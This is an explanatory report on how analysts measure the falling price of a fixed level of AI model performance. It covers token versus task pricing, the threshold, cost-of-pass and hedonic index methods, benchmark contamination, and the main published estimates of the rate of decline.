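# Tracking the Falling Price of a Fixed Level of Machine Cognitive Work

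## What the price of a fixed level of machine work measures

Language models are computer programs that read text and write replies. Companies sell access to them for work that people otherwise do themselves, such as answering scientific questions, writing software or reviewing documents, and the price of work at a given standard has fallen quickly. To track the fall, an analyst picks a standard of performance, called the capability level, such as 75% correct on a named examination. The analyst then finds the fixed-level price at successive dates, which is the lowest price per task at which any system on sale meets that standard.

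Economists have priced other things this way, most famously artificial light. Candles, oil lamps and electric bulbs are different goods, and a statistician who tracks each price separately misses most of what a household gains by moving from one to the next. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, chose lighting because illumination stays the same while the devices that produce it change, so he could price the light itself. He concluded that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800.

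The closest available measure of machine work is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Benchmark scores measure work much less precisely than lumens measure light, since two systems with the same score can differ in everything the test leaves out. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, may make this problem worse. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the AI data research institute Epoch AI, raises the concern that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. If so, the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of the work that score represents.

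### Tokens, training and inference

A model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its developer first trains it by running very large amounts of text and practice problems through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. The developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all users. Running the finished model is called inference, and its cost recurs with every use.

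OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how inference works. The basic step is a forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. The model processes new input in one intensive pass and stores the intermediate results. It then writes its answer at most a few tokens at a time, reading the stored results and adding to them at each step. When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine, it repeats this cycle many times within a single task.

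Sellers quote separate prices per million tokens for input and output, usually with a discount for input that the model has processed recently. As of July 30, 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A task in which it reads 50,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs 2.2 cents, with 1 cent for input and 1.2 cents for output. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same number of tokens would cost $1.

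### Price per token and price per task

That last comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, which they seldom do. The price per task is the price per token times the number of tokens used, and token use can change as much as token price. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, compared Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, but at the highest effort setting a task cost only about 60% more because Astra used fewer tokens. Astra also tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but cost $3.26 per task compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task, and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000.

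The price per token and the price of a fixed level of work can even move in opposite directions over time. Epoch AI looked at what it took to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Token use fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's price per token was higher.

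The opposite mistake, judging how expensive a model is by its token price alone, is more common. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They found much slower price declines than earlier work based on token prices, and they attribute the difference to this accounting, a later starting date and a larger sample of models.

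### Price and serving cost

The price a buyer pays also differs from the serving cost, which is what the seller spends to run the model. Luna, for example, launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the price cut as efficiency gains passed on to customers. OpenAI says that rewritten kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chips, helped lower serving costs by 20%, and that experiments on token generation made that step more than 15% more efficient. Even if both gains applied in full to Luna and multiplied together, they would lower its serving cost by only about 30%. Better distribution of requests across machines saved more, but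 OpenAI does not say how much. The rest of the cut may reflect a thinner margin or a launch price set well above cost, and outsiders cannot tell which.

The choice between price and serving cost depends on the analyst's question. A firm deciding whether to give a task to a machine responds to the price, regardless of why it is at that level. The serving cost is a better guide to the pace of technical progress, but sellers rarely publish it. Gundlach and colleagues address this by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it.

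### A rising frontier and a falling price

Reports that AI is getting cheaper and reports that it is getting more expensive are often both correct, because they describe different changes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the difference with a curve *s*(*x*), the score a model achieves when the user spends *x* on it. Most test results compare scores at a fixed level of spending. One can instead fix a score *S* and find the smallest spending that reaches it, *s*⁻¹(*S*). The fixed-level price at a given date is the lowest value of *s*⁻¹(*S*) among all the models then on sale.

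*S* has no price until a model reaches it. METR points out that new models often reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any expense. The price record for a capability level therefore begins on the day a system first reaches it, often at a very high price.

Results from two models show both a rise in the best performance and a fall in the price of a fixed level. In December 2024 OpenAI tested a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. The preview scored 75.7% at $200 per task, according to *Which AI reasoning model is best?*, a comparison by ARC Prize, which runs the test. No other system in that comparison scored above 61% or cost more than $5 per task. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at 49 cents per task, according to the forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis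 (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The price of that level of performance had fallen about 400-fold in eleven months.

The example is extreme, and OpenAI never sold the preview in the form it tested, so the $200 is a running cost and only loosely a market price. Frontier models had meanwhile improved. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% on the same puzzles, at a price presumed in the comment to be about $44 a task, roughly ninety times that of Gemini 3 Pro.

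Across three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to eighteen per year. They use a hypothetical example to show how both can happen. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference. Reaching the new record then costs ten times what the old record originally cost, even though matching the old score now costs a tenth of that amount.

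Their figures for the frontier rest on only the five to seven models per benchmark that ever held the record. The broader sample shows the same trend for GPQA Diamond, where scores rose about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of a run constant. The adjustment made less difference in mathematics and software engineering.

A buyer who can wait pays less for the same capability. Epoch AI imagines a complicated piece of software that the first capable AI can reproduce for $50,000. If the price of that capability falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Someone who always wants the newest capability pays roughly $50,000 each time.

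### What the price has to do with takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. The term also refers to the speed of that change. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of the debate has taken place, distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades, from a faster, hard takeoff. A definition from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is easier to connect with prices. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Both milestones require AI that can do the tasks and enough copies of it to replace everyone who does them.

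The price determines how many copies a budget can run. A budget of $1 million buys a million tasks at a dollar each, and thirteen million if the price falls thirteenfold. If some of that extra labor goes into AI research, it can speed up the next round of improvement, a feedback loop that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes. OpenAI's savings on GPT-5.6 are a small example, since Sol rewrote much of the code that made the models cheaper to run, although people directed the process. A rapid fall in the fixed-level price might therefore be an early sign of a fast takeoff. The weak point in this argument is that takeoff also requires capability. Running more copies of a system doesn't help with a task that the system cannot do, and the price of an old level doesn't directly indicate when a new one will arrive.

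### Converting between rates of decline

Analysts state the speed of the fall in several units, so the same trend can look dramatic or modest depending on the unit. If a price falls by a fraction *f* in each period and a year has *n* periods, the price falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)ⁿ over the year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the average fall at 47% a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53% of the price, so the yearly factor is 1/0.53⁴, or about 13. The quarterly percentages can't be added, because four falls of 47% would total 188%, and a price can't fall by more than 100%.

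| Decline as stated | Calculation | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter | 1/0.53⁴ | 12.7 |
| 32% a quarter | 1/0.68⁴ | 4.7 |
| 40% a year | 1/0.60 | 1.67 |
| Threefold in eight months | 3^(12/8) | 5.2 |
| Halving every three months | 2⁴ | 16 |
| Log rate of 2 a year | e² | 7.4 |

A price that falls 40% per year is divided by 1.67 over a year, while one that falls 47% per quarter is divided by 12.7, even though the two percentages look similar.

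Log rates come from statistical work, where analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. If the natural logarithm falls by *r* a year, the price falls by a factor of e^*r* a year. With two observations, *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier price to the later one, divided by the years between them. In data that Epoch AI compiled, the cheapest tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, went from $60 per million in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. Here *r* is ln(60/0.07) divided by 2.87 years, or 2.35, so the price fell by a factor of about 10.5 a year. The start date matters a good deal. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-3 to $20 per million tokens by September 2022, and starting there gives a factor of 15 a year.

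A 30% yearly improvement in hardware can mean that the same performance costs 30% less or that a dollar buys 30% more performance. To remove the effect of cheaper chips from their estimates, Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year, so they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the title of the estimate they cite, by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, describes performance per dollar as improving by around 30% a year. Taken literally, that is a factor of 1.3 and a price fall of only 23%. Using 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises their adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond from 3.7-fold a year to 4.1-fold, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate. Compounded over ten years, the gap between 1.3 and 1.43 would grow to a factor of about 2.6.

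## Finding the cheapest way to reach a chosen level

Most analysts who measure the rate of decline use the threshold method, which tracks the fixed-level price in five steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score *S*.
2. List every system on sale, at every reasoning setting, that scores at least *S*.
3. Compute the price per task of each one.
4. Keep the cheapest at each date.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price over time.

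In symbols, the fixed-level price at date *t* is

P(S, t) = min (p_in × n_in + p_out × n_out),

where p_in and p_out are a system's prices per input and output token, n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens it uses on an average task, and the minimum runs over all systems on sale at *t* that score at least *S*. The fitted line is ln P = a − rt, where *r* is the yearly log rate of decline. Published results run from about fivefold to several hundredfold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from choices made within these five steps.

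### Choosing the test and the score

One well-known estimate sets its capability level at GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. This is a weak standard, because each question has four answer choices and random guessing earns 25%. Once the smallest models on sale can meet it, the series tracks the price of tiny models rather than the price of difficult scientific work. A level close to 100% also causes problems, because the test is saturated, as researchers call it when systems of quite different ability get similar scores near the top and some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions.

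Leaked tests are harder to spot. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can score higher than it would on new questions. When this happens more often with recent cheap models than with older expensive ones, the price appears to fall faster than it does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much leaks can affect a price index for the whole market. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged as contaminated hardly changed the ranking of the models but shifted the yearly rate of decline by 0.49 log points, or a factor of 1.6, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that a price trend is sound.

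Chance affects the result too. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a model that gets 75% right on average will often score three points higher or lower on a single run. The threshold method keeps the cheapest model that passes, which favors models that passed by luck, and this happens more often as a tester tries more low-priced models. Repeated runs reduce the problem. Epoch AI runs many models through a benchmark 8 to 16 times, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

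### Listing the systems and their settings

Most current models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. Each setting has its own score and price, so it counts as a separate system when looking for the cheapest way to reach a chosen level. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna scores 33.9 on the composite Intelligence Index at low effort, 47.0 at high effort and 50.1 at the next setting up, according to *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro.

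Reasoning effort has a large effect on price. The *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* used OpenAI's models to produce images in a text-based format. Luna wrote 1,258 output tokens at low effort and 13,040 at maximum effort, which raised the cost from 0.76 to 7.83 cents at its launch price. GPT-5.6 Terra's tokens cost two and a half times as much, but its total at high effort was 3.74 cents, less than half of Luna's at maximum effort. Token counts from one run are noisy. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly fewer tokens at high effort than at medium.

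An analyst who tests each model only at its default or highest reasoning setting will often miss the cheapest way to reach the chosen level. Most older models had no such settings, so this omission inflates recent prices but not early ones, and the measured decline is too slow. Gundlach and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating different reasoning levels of the same model as separate models.

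### Pricing a task

The simplest shortcut is to compare prices per token without counting tokens, which overstates the fall in price whenever newer models write longer answers. The shortcut caused little error in data from 2023 and 2024, when the models that set new price lows answered without long reasoning, but it would be seriously misleading today.

Multiplying price by tokens still requires choosing which provider's price to use. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, found that the same model often costs ten times as much from one provider as from another. Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price available, which suits a method that looks for the cheapest route. Their result therefore applies to a buyer who compares providers and accepts slower service.

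Discounts cause trouble of several kinds:

- *Free offers.* Gundlach and colleagues drop any model listed at zero, on the view that these are mostly promotions. A single zero would make the logarithm undefined, and a price close to zero would drag the fitted line down with it.
- *Stored input.* Luna's discounted price for input it has already processed is $0.02 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. On GPQA Diamond the amounts are small enough to ignore. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, stored input makes up a significant part of the bill. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for it and applied current ones throughout.
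- *Temporary prices.* Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a price it initially planned to raise later. Anyone updating a series that month had to decide whether to count it.

Past prices are hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues took theirs from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, but some of the pages failed to load. If two usable copies are six months apart, a price cut can appear in their data months after it took effect.

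### Keeping the cheapest and fitting the line

How an analyst fits the trend line can matter as much as the prices themselves. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025), Cottier, Snodin and colleagues took a well-known model's score as the level and recorded each later model that matched it at a new low price per token. They had six prices for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond.

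| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 (Microsoft) | $0.12 | 53% |

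Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to these points and reported that the price fell 40-fold a year. Other reasonable methods give quite different rates for the same six prices. Using just the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year. Recording the lowest available price once a month and fitting a line to the 22 monthly values gives about 90-fold. The monthly figure is so high because nearly all of the fall came in spring 2024, with long flat stretches on either side, and a line fitted to a series of that shape is steeper than one drawn between its ends.

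The fitted rate also has a wide margin of error because it rests on six points. Treating them as independent gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 4-fold to 400-fold a year. Without Phi 4, the estimate rises from about 40-fold to about 76-fold, so an analyst who stopped in the summer of 2024 would have reported nearly twice the rate.

Adding more levels helps less than it seems to, because the same cheap models appear in many of the series. Phi 4 supplies the last and lowest price in nine of the 21 series across the six benchmarks. If its price was unusually low, or if it did unusually well on tests relative to other work, all nine estimates would be wrong.

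The lowest available price can also rise, because providers sometimes stop hosting an old model and the remaining offers cost more. Gundlach and colleagues exclude such increases because they do not regard them as a change in price for performance. But buyers who relied on the cheaper offer do have to pay more, and a series that records only new lows will not show this increase.

### How fast the price has fallen

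Three studies give the main estimates. The most recent is *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), also from Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye summarize it.

| Study | Benchmarks | Data from | Price used | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 6 | 2021–2025 | per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 2024–2025 | per benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
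| Emberson and Roodman | 5 | 2023–2026 | per question | 13-fold on average |

The most quoted figure, 900-fold a year, is also the least reliable. It is based on only four prices for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, all from between May and December 2024. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, and 900-fold is what the yearly decline would be if the price kept falling at that speed. Cottier and colleagues point out that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on the MMLU test fell about ninefold a year over 19 months.

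Tracking a single level can easily give an extreme number. In CatalystNeuro's post, a level on the Intelligence Index that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. At that rate, the price would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year. CatalystNeuro estimates that the price of a given level fell about thirtyfold over the preceding year, and expects a fall of about a hundredfold over a year at the current pace. The company wanted to use the cheaper models to check about ten thousand scientific papers for reuse of shared datasets. The full pass now costs a little over $100 and would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices.

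Gundlach and colleagues depart from the threshold method in their main estimate. They pool models with many different scores and fit

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as much as a rise from 90% to about 96%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in log price over time at a constant score. Before fitting the line, they remove every model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

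Pooling uses far more of the data. From 53 price points for GPQA Diamond, they estimate that the price fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they estimate 11.7-fold, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, they had 13 points and found 4.7-fold, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility that the price rose, so we can conclude very little about software engineering from it.

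Pooling applies one β₂ to every score level, even though the price falls faster at some levels than at others. Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond models into score ranges and tracked the cheapest model in each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest range but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

Emberson and Roodman find a similar pattern and relate it to how long ago a score was first reached. The price of reaching a new score falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a capability nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

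This affects price forecasts. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, a price falls 169-fold in two years. If the rate instead starts at 75-fold and the log rate declines steadily to its two-year value, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, roughly 350-fold in total. The average rate therefore understates how fast the price of a new capability falls, and overstates the decline once the capability is older.

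How fast the price falls also depends on the subject of the test. Emberson and Roodman find declines of 39–43% a quarter on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% a quarter in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year). The fall can be uneven even within mathematics. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the price of a fixed score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A measurement of that series in spring 2026 would have shown almost no decline.

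The gap between 13-fold and Gundlach and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold is small compared with these differences. Emberson and Roodman's data run into the summer of 2026 and include steep price cuts made after Gundlach and colleagues stopped collecting data. Emberson and Roodman's data also cover only the cheapest system at each level. When Gundlach and colleagues kept all models in the regression, including those that were never the best buy, their GPQA Diamond estimate dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Indexes that cover the whole market show even slower declines. A reasonable working estimate is that the lowest price of reaching a given score falls 5- to 15-fold a year, and much faster in the first months.

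### A 725-fold fall, checked

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that a model released on January 31, 2025 reached that score for an average of $0.30 a question, and that Luna matched it just under 18 months later for $0.0004. They report a 725-fold fall, presumably calculated from more exact prices, since the rounded ones give 750-fold. A 725-fold fall over 18 months is about 80-fold a year, close to the rate they find for new capability levels and six times their average.

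They call the January model o3, and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, and TechSpot repeat the name. But OpenAI released o3-mini that day, a smaller and cheaper model, and the full o3 followed in mid-April. The summary therefore doesn't make clear which model cost 30 cents. If it was o3, the price fell by the same factor over about fifteen and a half months, or about 165-fold per year.

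TechSpot gives the level that Epoch AI tracked as 81.25%, which seems to conflict with 75%. The two would agree if the 75% is corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, the usual correction is (score − 0.25)/0.75, which turns a raw score of 81.25% into exactly 75%. Anyone reproducing the example needs to settle this first, because a model with a raw score between the two figures would pass one standard and fail the other.

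Luna's price also depends on the date. At its launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens, which is very little for a hard physics or chemistry question. OpenAI's 80% cut to $1.20 took effect on July 30, 2026, one day short of 18 months after the January release. At that price, $0.0004 buys up to 333 tokens, so the figure is almost certainly based on the lower price. Without the cut, the same answers would have cost about $0.002 each, and the price would have fallen 145-fold, a fifth as much.

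### Paying for wrong answers

A price per question treats right and wrong answers alike, although a buyer usually wants only right ones. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the price of an attempt by its chance of success:

cost-of-pass = C / R,

where *C* is the price per attempt and *R* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a buyer needs 1/*R* of them on average to get one success. A model that charges 2 cents and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 10 cents. One that charges 6 cents and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 6.7 cents, so it is cheaper despite charging three times as much per attempt.

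The formula assumes that the buyer can recognize a correct answer at no cost. That is nearly true for code with good automatic tests, but far from true for a legal opinion. If checking each attempt costs *V*, the expected cost becomes (C + V)/R. If each check costs 5 cents, the expected cost rises to 35 cents for the weaker model and about 12 cents for the stronger one. Checking costs therefore favor reliable models, and they slow the fall in the price of finished work unless checking becomes cheaper too.

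An average benchmark score can mislead because it can hide problems that a model never solves. A model that scores 50% may have an even chance on every problem, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the rest. In the second case, the cost-of-pass for the unsolved problems is infinite, because repeated attempts never succeed. Erol and colleagues therefore take the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert, whose cost they approximate by the price of hiring one. They call this the frontier cost-of-pass, and it stays finite as long as an expert can solve the problem.

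Cost-of-pass divides a model's price by its score, so it gives the same rate of decline as the threshold method when two systems have the same score. The two methods give different rates when a cheap model scores well above the chosen level. For example, Phi 4 cost 312 times less per token than GPT-4 and answered 53% of GPQA Diamond correctly, against GPT-4's 33%. If their answers were equally long, the price of a correct answer fell about 500-fold. The threshold method ignores the extra accuracy, so it underestimates the decline in cases like this.

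Erol and colleagues found that the frontier cost-of-pass for complex quantitative problems halved every few months over roughly a year. Gundlach and colleagues quote these results as a fall of 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. At those rates, the cost halves about every two and a half months on MATH-500 and every seven months on the AIME. Small models had the lowest cost-of-pass on basic quantitative tasks, large models on tasks that depend on knowledge, and reasoning models, despite their higher token prices, on complex quantitative problems. Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is used, and found that the gain in accuracy rarely justified the extra cost.

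## Building a price index for the whole market

A buyer who always moves to the cheapest system that meets the standard sees the price fall 5- to 15-fold a year. Many buyers move slowly because they have built software around a particular model. An index for the whole market averages the prices of all models for sale, including those a careful buyer would no longer choose.

Averaging prices across models slows the measured fall. Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens, and an eleventh that is just as good arrives at $1. The fixed-level price drops by 90%. The geometric mean of all the prices, the kind of average most of these indexes use, drops by only 19% because ten of the eleven prices haven't changed.

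### Three models and two months

The simplest market-wide index, called a matched-model index, compares each product only with itself, so nobody has to judge how much better one product is than another. For every product on sale in two consecutive months, a statistician divides the new price by the old one. The statistician then averages these ratios across products and chains the monthly averages together. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in the consumer price index.

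The drawback appears when improvements arrive as new products. Zhu illustrates it with three invented models, each more capable than the last. A similar example, with invented prices per million tokens, makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

| Model | Capability | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | not yet on sale | $2 |

C is more capable than B at half the price, but the matched-model index shows no change. The prices of A and B stayed the same, and C has no earlier price to compare with. C enters the calculation in month 3, but if it still costs $2 then, the index again shows no change and never captures the improvement.

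A hedonic index uses regression to put a value on the improvement:

1. Regress the logarithm of price on capability, with a separate intercept for each month. In this example, each extra point of capability goes with a price 1.74 times as high.
2. Find the change in average capability. It rises from 1.5 to 2, and half a point is worth a factor of √1.74, or 1.32.
3. Find the change in average price. The geometric mean is $2 in both months.
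4. Divide the price change by the value of the extra capability. This gives 1/1.32, or 0.76, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen 24%.

The threshold method gives a different price change for each capability level. The cheapest model with a capability of at least 2 cost $4 in month 1 and $2 in month 2, a 50% fall. At a capability of at least 1, the price didn't change. The hedonic figure is between the two because it covers the whole market.

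The hedonic result depends heavily on the value of a point of capability, which the regression infers from posted prices. An extra point multiplies the price by 4 in month 1 alone, but by only 1.41 in month 2 alone, because B is still on sale at $4 even though C is better and cheaper. The quality-adjusted fall would be 50% using the month 1 value and 16% using the month 2 value.

### Applying both methods to real prices

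Zhu calculated both kinds of index for text and code models, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Most of the price history comes from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. Some archived pages no longer display their price tables, so Zhu extracted the data from the pages' underlying code. He combined input and output prices in a ratio of three to one.

No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimated one capability number per model from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers:

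logit(s_mk) = a_k (θ_m − d_k) + ε_mk.

Here s_mk is the score of model *m* on benchmark *k*, θ_m is the model's capability, d_k is the benchmark's difficulty, a_k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and ε_mk is random error. Zhu fixed the scale by setting a = 1 and d = 0 for GPQA Diamond. A model with θ = 0 should therefore score about 50% on that test, and one with θ = 1.1 about 75%. To link older and newer models, Zhu first fitted ten anchor benchmarks that had enough scores from both, then held their values fixed while fitting the rest.

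The price regression is the same as in the three-model example:

log p_et = α + βθ_e + δ_t + ε_et,

where p_et is the price of listing *e* in month *t*, β is the value of capability, and δ_t is the effect of the month, which traces the price at constant capability. Zhu re-estimated the regression over a moving 13-month window because the market's valuation of capability changes over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index falls at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or 7%. The hedonic index falls at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The average posted price rises slightly, so all of the quality-adjusted decline comes from the greater capability of the models on sale.

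Most of the decline came in a few steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the decline in either month. Starting the series in February 2025 instead of January lowers the yearly rate to 0.43 because it leaves out the February drop.

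The index shows no fall from January to July 2026. It rose by an estimated 0.05 log points, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28. Data on actual payments show a similar pause. YipitData, which tracks large firms' cloud spending and developers' use of models, found that effective token prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May, after much steeper falls in late 2025.

The pause didn't last, but Zhu's index ends too early to show what followed. His July prices probably miss OpenAI's price cut for Luna at the end of that month. A matched-model index would capture such a cut, since Luna was already on sale. How poorly matched-model indexes perform therefore depends on whether sellers change the prices of existing models, which they mostly didn't in 2025.

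The first version of Zhu's paper included prices for August 2026 and reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year. Zhu later dropped that month because its prices came from live web pages, while all the earlier ones came from archived copies. The live pages listed a different set of models and sellers. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the apparent drop mostly reflected the change of source. Anyone maintaining a series like this should collect prices from both the old and new sources for a few months before switching.

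Averaging over the whole market explains only part of the gap between these rates and Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025, a measure close to the threshold method. That price fell at a log rate of 0.46 a year, slightly slower than his hedonic index. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, the rate was 0.84, or 2.3-fold a year. Both rates are probably well below 13-fold partly because models had already passed both thresholds when the series began, so the series excludes the steep early drop in the price of a new capability. A price per token also leaves out savings from shorter answers and lower reasoning settings.

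### How much the rate depends on the tests

A model's capability θ is an estimate, and Zhu tried three ways of handling the error in it. The method he registered in advance replaces each estimate with random draws from its range of likely values. Because the draws don't depend on prices, they weaken the measured link between capability and price and slow the measured decline. A second method pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that entered the market in the same month, and a third uses every estimate unchanged. Zhu says the data can't show which method is correct.

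Zhu also checked the ten anchors for signs that their questions had leaked into training data. The ideal check compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the anchors are older than nearly every model in the data. He instead tested whether models of similar overall capability but from different years scored differently on each benchmark. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed such a difference, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. Leaks could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

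Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six suspect tests. The new ranking of models has a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the yearly log rates of decline are quite different:

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Pulled toward the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
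| Taken at face value | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The rate changes because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. When the estimates are taken at face value, dropping the suspect tests cuts the median value of one standard deviation of capability from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price. The gain in average capability hardly changes, so the same improvement counts for about half as much. The fall in the three-model example likewise depended on which month supplied the value of a point.

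With random draws, the rate changes by only 0.17, and the interval for that change includes zero. The effect of the suspect tests is therefore not firmly established under that method, though it is clear under the other two. The central estimates of the rate run from 0.34 to 0.89, which means prices fall 29% to 59% a year, and a published index should show that range.

### The price of a completed task

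All of these figures are prices per token. To estimate the price of completed work, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The three resulting series move in different directions. With random draws, two rise at log rates of 0.31 and 0.79 a year, and the third falls at 0.48. Every confidence interval includes zero, so he concludes that the data don't establish a quality-adjusted decline. The first version of the paper reported a result for completed tasks, which Zhu withdrew in the revision.

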